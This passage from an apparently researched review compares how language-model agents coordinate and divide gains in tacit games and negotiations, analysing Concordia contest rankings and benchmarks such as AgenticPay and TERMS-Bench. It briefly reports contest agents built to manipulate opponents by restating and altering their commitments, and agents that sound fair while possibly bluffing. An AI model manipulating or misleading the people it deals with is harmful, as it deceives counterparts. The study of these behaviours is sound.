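| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

Megamind fell from first place to last, going from 111 points ahead of the baseline to 26 behind. The order of the top five in the first stage meant little, since a 26-point lead on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. But Megamind's reversal against the baseline is larger, and suggests that a strong result with one set of unfamiliar partners may not carry over to another.

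Cgcal's developer designed it to look for common ground while taking its own expected profit into account. Megamind's developers designed it to choose whichever of several "expert" personalities would best counter its opponents. A single final with six agents is too little evidence to conclude that seeking common ground works better among capable partners.

Some teams treated the contest as adversarial. The developers of peace_agent described its environment as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always another's loss. They had it manipulate opponents by repeating and altering what those opponents had said they would do. Other teams built agents to detect copies of themselves or possible colluders, much as in the Melting Pot contest. Two of these agents, Secret AIgent and Sherlock, came 20th and 23rd out of 26 in the first stage, counting the baseline.

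A language model read the agents' conversations and rated each agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness and empathy. These ratings were the closest thing to a measure of fairness, and agents with higher ratings tended to earn higher payoffs. This is mildly encouraging, but an agent can sound fair without dealing fairly. In one exchange, a merchant named Maeve says she paid two coins each for some bruised apples, offers them at one and a half, and then suggests one and a quarter because that "seems fair". She loses three quarters of a coin on every apple if she is telling the truth, but she may be bluffing and making a good profit. Another merchant, Ivy, calls her own offer fair to both sides but never reaches a deal.

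Contestants often found that their agents' actions didn't match what the agents had said, so payoffs would be better evidence than the agents' words. The Game Master calculated scores for both the tested agents and their partners, so the organisers could have compared them. But their published rankings and trait ratings don't show how the gains were divided.

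## Language models in tacit games and negotiations

The agents in the Concordia contest could talk, which made it hard to tell whether they acted fairly or only sounded fair. Tacit games avoid this problem because players choose without communicating. Researchers have tested language models in several tacit games that economists first tried on people, and in longer negotiations where the models do talk. Companies replace these models every few months, so each result applies only to the versions named.

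### Choosing the same option

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the lists of options that Bardsley and colleagues had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main analysis, from 2026, covers seven models that anyone can download: Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70 billion parameters each), Qwen 2 and 2.5 (72 billion each), and GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. They asked the models each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options.

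They scored the answers with a coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random chose the same option. If n players answered and mⱼ of them chose option j, the index is

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised index. With five options, the index is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and 5 if everyone chooses the same one. The next table gives the average index for people and for two families of models.

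| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, "pick" | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, "coordinate" | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, "pick" | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, "coordinate" | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead over people is largest under "pick", where nobody was trying to match. People choosing freely choose different things, while models from one family tend to give similar answers. Under "coordinate", where the aim was to match, people matched much more often than under "pick", but the models only slightly more often.

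Aharon and colleagues write that people clearly outperformed the models in Nottingham, which these figures don't support. Part of the difference may be due to their main comparison pooling all seven models, since the Llama models could agree on one option and the Qwen models on another. But they also say that people still outperformed individual model families there, and their own table contradicts this for Llama.

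The models' worst failures are more informative than their averages. One Nottingham list was Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When researchers told the models in the prompt that they and their partner came from Nottingham, and asked what people from there would like to do, nearly all of them chose Saturday night and the index rose to 4.74.

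Another list was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When Aharon and colleagues advised the models to choose an option that differed from the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. This raised their index to 2.86, close to the human figure of 2.88. But a person and a model would rarely have matched, because the two groups favoured different places.

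The result was similar when the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People chose money and reached an index of 4.33. With the plain prompt, the models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71. When advised to look for something different, they chose "nothing" most often and scored 3.25.

A group's index therefore measures how well its members match each other, like a self-play score. Aharon and colleagues also mixed human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B, which is closer to cross-play. In the "coordinate" condition with the plain prompt, adding the model's answers lowered the human index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the prompt about local culture, the index fell by 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

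Longer reasoning didn't help the GPT-oss models. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, language models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. With the Nottingham prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. Both reasons for passing over 2000 are clever, but they are useful here only if the partner is likely to think of them too.

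### Claiming discs from recorded partners

In the Bargaining Table game, two players occupy squares on a 9 × 9 board with several valuable discs scattered around it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc either to itself or to its partner. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its full value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value, even if each left it to the other.

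A player can assign five discs in 32 ways. When both players choose the same assignment, whichever it is, neither can gain by changing it alone, and their payoffs add up to the full value of the discs. The sum of the payoffs therefore measures only how well the players matched, not how they divided the discs.

Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss play against the recorded choices of university students, which Dor Mizrahi and colleagues collected for a 2020 study. The table gives payoffs over ten boards for several players in the blue seat, always with a human partner in the orange seat.

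| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Human partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |
| Assigns each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B, plain prompt | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B, plain prompt | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 |

The two models did equally well by their own payoffs, but the larger model's partners averaged 13 points more than the smaller model's partners. The students' recorded choices were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the models.

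We can also use the payoffs to work out where the discs went, and so how the models differed. When both players claim every disc, each loses 20.8, which is 20% of the total value, so the discs must be worth 104 altogether. Compared with a disc that only one player claims, a contested disc lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1.4 times its value, because neither player gets it and each loses a further 20% of its value as a penalty.

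| Value of discs | GPT-oss-20B | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Model got | 36.6 | 34.7 |
| Partner got | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Contested | 40.5 | 31.0 |

The larger model gave up 11.3 more in value from discs that its partners had claimed, which reduced its penalties by 2.3 and raised its partners' payoffs by 13.6. It also failed to claim 1.8 more in value from discs that its partners had left for it, which lowered its score by 2.2. The two changes almost cancelled out in its own score.

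Claiming every disc earned more than any other strategy in the table because the penalty is so small. Suppose a partner will leave you a disc worth v with probability p. If you claim it, you average pv − 0.2(1 − p)v. If you assign it to your partner, you average −0.2pv. Claiming is better when p is above one in seven, so a selfish player should give way only when it is very sure that its partner will claim the disc. If each player lost the disc's full value in a disagreement, the threshold would rise to one in three.

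The player who claims everything relies on partners who leave something for it, as Bully does in chicken. It ranks first here by its own payoff, but its partners would have done better not to play at all.

GPT-oss-120B earned less than its partners in the table, probably because of the layout of the boards rather than generosity. When Aharon and colleagues also tried the model in the orange seat, it earned 33.6 and its human partners earned 27.7. The orange player did better both times, as it did when people played each other.

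The instructions were also a poor guide to how the gains would be divided. Telling GPT-oss-20B to maximise its own payoff reduced that payoff to 25.3. Telling it to maximise the pair's total raised its own payoff to 29.9, its highest with any prompt, while its partners got 18.1, slightly less than with the plain prompt.

Recorded partners allow a clean comparison, but they can't react. A student who kept losing discs to a greedy player might get annoyed and claim more on the next board, which would punish the greed, or might give up and claim less, which would reward it. The recordings also can't show whether the students would have made the same choices if they had known their partner was a language model.

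### Whose favourite, and when

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Elif Akata and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), an early study, found that language models were poor at taking turns. The models played repeated games, including ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky, which the paper calls by its older name, Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4, a model from 2023, kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move before making its own.

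The improvement shows that GPT-4 could recognise the pattern but had failed to use it. Alternating is only weak evidence of fairness, however, because a selfish player would do it too, as with Melting Pot's turn-takers. If a match gives 10 points to the player who gets its favourite and 7 to the other, a player whose partner alternates averages 5 points a round by always insisting on its favourite and 8.5 by alternating.

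In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) used these payoffs in a much larger comparison that April, with 25 models and 38 games. The models knew the game had ten rounds, and they could see all earlier choices. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and varied the letters and their order.

A second version of the game controls for label bias by swapping the payoffs, so the option that gave the first player 10 now gives it 7. A model in the first seat that always chooses the first option out of habit seems to insist on the higher payoff in the original version and to defer to its partner in the swapped one. A model that is choosing the higher payoff switches options when the payoffs are swapped. Averaging the two versions makes the habitual model look even-handed, so the control is useful for judging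 fairness only if the tester reports the versions separately.

Affonso instead reports one coordination rate per model, from 0.62 to 0.85, pooled over both versions and four other games. One of the other games is matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so perfect play produces a match only half the time. A model could therefore be excellent at all six games and still score well below 1. The pooled rates also don't show who got their favourite or whether the players took turns.

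The nine frontier models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, met only programmed partners. In Battle of the Sexes, one partner always chose the first option, one always chose the second and one alternated. A model that always chose its favourite option would match these partners 100%, 0% and 50% of the time. A model that worked out each partner's pattern would match all three nearly every time, whether it was fair or entirely selfish. None of these partners gave way, so the comparison could not show whether a model would take advantage of a partner that did.

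In other games in the comparison, models demand a share of a pie, much as in Young's model of bargaining. Affonso argues that how often a model cooperates in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't predict how much it will demand, because models that played each other demanded between 32% and 51% of the pie regardless of how often they cooperated. This evidence is limited because the most cooperative models, four versions of Claude with cooperation rates of about 70%, played only against programmed partners. Among the models that played each other, the highest cooperation rate was 57%, for Gemini 3 Flash.

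Small demands aren't always good for the pair either. Anthropic's models asked for between 32% and 41% of the pie. Two players who each ask for 41% treat each other equally but leave 18% unclaimed, and two who each ask for 32% leave 36% unclaimed.

Cooperation rates also changed sharply between model versions, falling from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who tested how one model treats partners would have little reason to expect the same behaviour from its successor.

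*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games instead of repeated ones. Each model played against separate copies of itself and was told that its partners ran the same model. Two were hosted commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The other 11 were downloadable models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

Each score depends on the pair's total payoff, a. Let N be the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best possible total and W the worst possible total. The score is (a − N)/(O − N) when a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) when a is below N. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 3 and 2, N is 2.4, O is 5 and W is 0. In this game, a score of 0 means that the copies did as well as two self-interested players choosing at random in the mixed equilibrium, and a score of 1 means that they always chose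 the same event.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, below its results in games where both copies wanted the same outcome. In the two-option game, a score in that range would mean the copies met roughly 72% to 79% of the time. This conversion is approximate because the published score averages over versions with up to five options. Gemma 4 e4B, a small model, scored −0.88, which would mean its copies met about 6% of the time. Two copies would fail like this if each insisted on its own favourite or if each deferred to the other. The score can't distinguish these cases because the total payoff is the same in both.

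A perfect score is just as ambiguous. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the option labels between trials, so two copies that always chose the first option listed would share the better outcome over time and score 1. A pair that always chose the first player's favourite option would also score 1.

The copies' success is also little evidence that they would succeed with strangers. In Hayler and colleagues' signalling game, programs that did almost perfectly in self-play did no better than guessing when paired with programs from other models.

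### Deals that waste part of the gain

Models that can talk can avoid a mismatch more easily, because they can keep making offers until one is acceptable. They usually reach agreement. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over shopping, food delivery, rides and flats. Buyers and sellers exchange messages and proposed contracts for up to 20 rounds.

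A contract covers the price and other terms, such as the delivery date, the returns policy or the length of a lease. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, but changing the other terms can create value. If next-day delivery is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $4, adding it to the contract gives them another $6 to share. Each side knows only its own preferences, so the agents have to discover such trades by talking.

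Few negotiations ran out of time, as the next table shows. The last three columns are scores out of 100 for the buyer, the seller and the deal as a whole.

| Model | Ran out of time | Buyer | Seller | Whole deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 45.6 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 34.9 | 32.8 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 30.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 25.1 |
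| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 21.8 | 23.3 | 22.9 |

Between 92% and 99% of negotiations therefore ended before the limit. Liu and colleagues count a contract that leaves either side worse off than no deal as a failure, so these figures aren't exactly deal rates. But the agreements fell well short of the largest possible gain. On average, the two sides together captured between 57% (InternVL3-38B) and 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of it.

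Liu and colleagues then counted the agreements that came within 5% of the largest possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came this close most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. They called an agreement balanced if the product of the two sides' gains, each measured as a fraction of the largest joint gain, was at least 0.20. No model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of its agreements, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 8.5% and GPT-5.4 at 8.1%.

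The standard for balance is fairly loose. If the two sides capture the whole gain, the product stays above 0.20 until one side's share passes 72%. Even so, fewer than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's near-efficient agreements met the standard, compared with more than half of GPT-5.4's. Skill at finding valuable trades seems at least partly separate from a tendency to share the proceeds.

However, full efficiency may be too high a standard. The agents were told to keep their preferences confidential, and a seller who won't say that fast delivery is cheap makes it harder for the buyer to ask for it. People with the same instructions would probably miss some good trades too.

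The score for the whole deal combines efficiency and balance, so readers can't tell from it whether a deal was inefficient or unbalanced. It depends mainly on four times the product of the two fractions, a version of the Nash product. An agreement that captures the whole gain and splits it 72 to 28 gets 0.81 on this measure, and so does one that wastes a tenth of the gain and splits the rest equally. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting both sides' gains for every agreement, and these plots are more useful than the headline score.

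An unequal deal in this test can't show that one model takes more than another, because the same model played all the buyers and sellers. But the role did affect the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better as a buyer than as a seller, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct did better as sellers. A tester who tried a model only as a buyer could mistake an advantage of the role for a trait of the model.

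### Who gets the better price

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that when two language models negotiate, nobody can tell which of them caused the result. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, replaces one model with a simulated negotiator. A program decides what this negotiator offers and when it accepts, and GPT-5.2 only puts these decisions into words. The researchers know the negotiator's private limit, which is the highest price it will pay or the lowest it will take, but the tested agent doesn't.

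The two sides bargain only over a price, so the rate of agreement measures efficiency and the price measures how they divide the gains. AgenticPay's contracts mix efficiency and division.

Each agent played 1,800 negotiations. In 600 of them, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal. Only one of the 13 models, Qwen3.6-Plus, agreed to a deal in these cases, and it did so once. The next table covers the other 1,200 negotiations. The two sides' gains always add up to the distance between their limits, so the last column shows the part the agent didn't get.

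| Agent | Reached a deal | Agent's share of the gain | Counterpart's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 54% | 46% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 64% |
| Concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 39% | 61% |

The last row shows a simple program that, with every offer, gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit. It reached a deal as often as any language model, so a high deal rate is little evidence of skill. The newer models have nearly the same deal rates, but the division of the gain varies widely among them.

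Zhang and colleagues rank the agents by the gain they captured for themselves, which puts Claude Opus 4.6 first. Ranking them by how close they came to an equal split would put Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and GPT-5.4 first. Neither ranking is right for every purpose, since a person who sends an agent to buy a car wants a good price and may feel that the dealer can protect its own interests. The averages can't show whether GPT-5.4 usually split the gain evenly or took nearly all of it in some negotiations and very little in others.

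A large share against this program doesn't guarantee the same share against a capable partner. The program makes concessions by the same fixed rules with every agent. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 negotiated with each other, they couldn't both get 70% of the gain. They might split it equally, or each might hold out long enough to lose the deal, and the test doesn't show which would happen.

The counterpart's tone affected the models too. In some negotiations its messages reflected its real attitude, and in others they revealed little about it. All 13 models captured less when the messages were informative. The loss ranged from about 1% of the available gain for GPT-5.4 to 6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to models conceding too much when the counterpart sounded warm. They treat this as a failure, and it is one if the agent's only job is to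 get the best price. Someone looking for fair agents might want to know whether the model was easily swayed by warmth or was returning goodwill.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues could help separate fairness from self-interest. They told some models the counterpart's private limit, urgency and bargaining stance. A fair agent could use the limit to find the price halfway between the two sides, while a selfish one could use it to push the price as far as the counterpart would go. The information raised Claude Opus 4.7's earnings above those of the reference policy the researchers had computed to maximise earnings. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from the same information. If it had been the only model tested, its low earnings might have looked like restraint, but it also failed to reach a deal in nearly half of the negotiations where one was possible.
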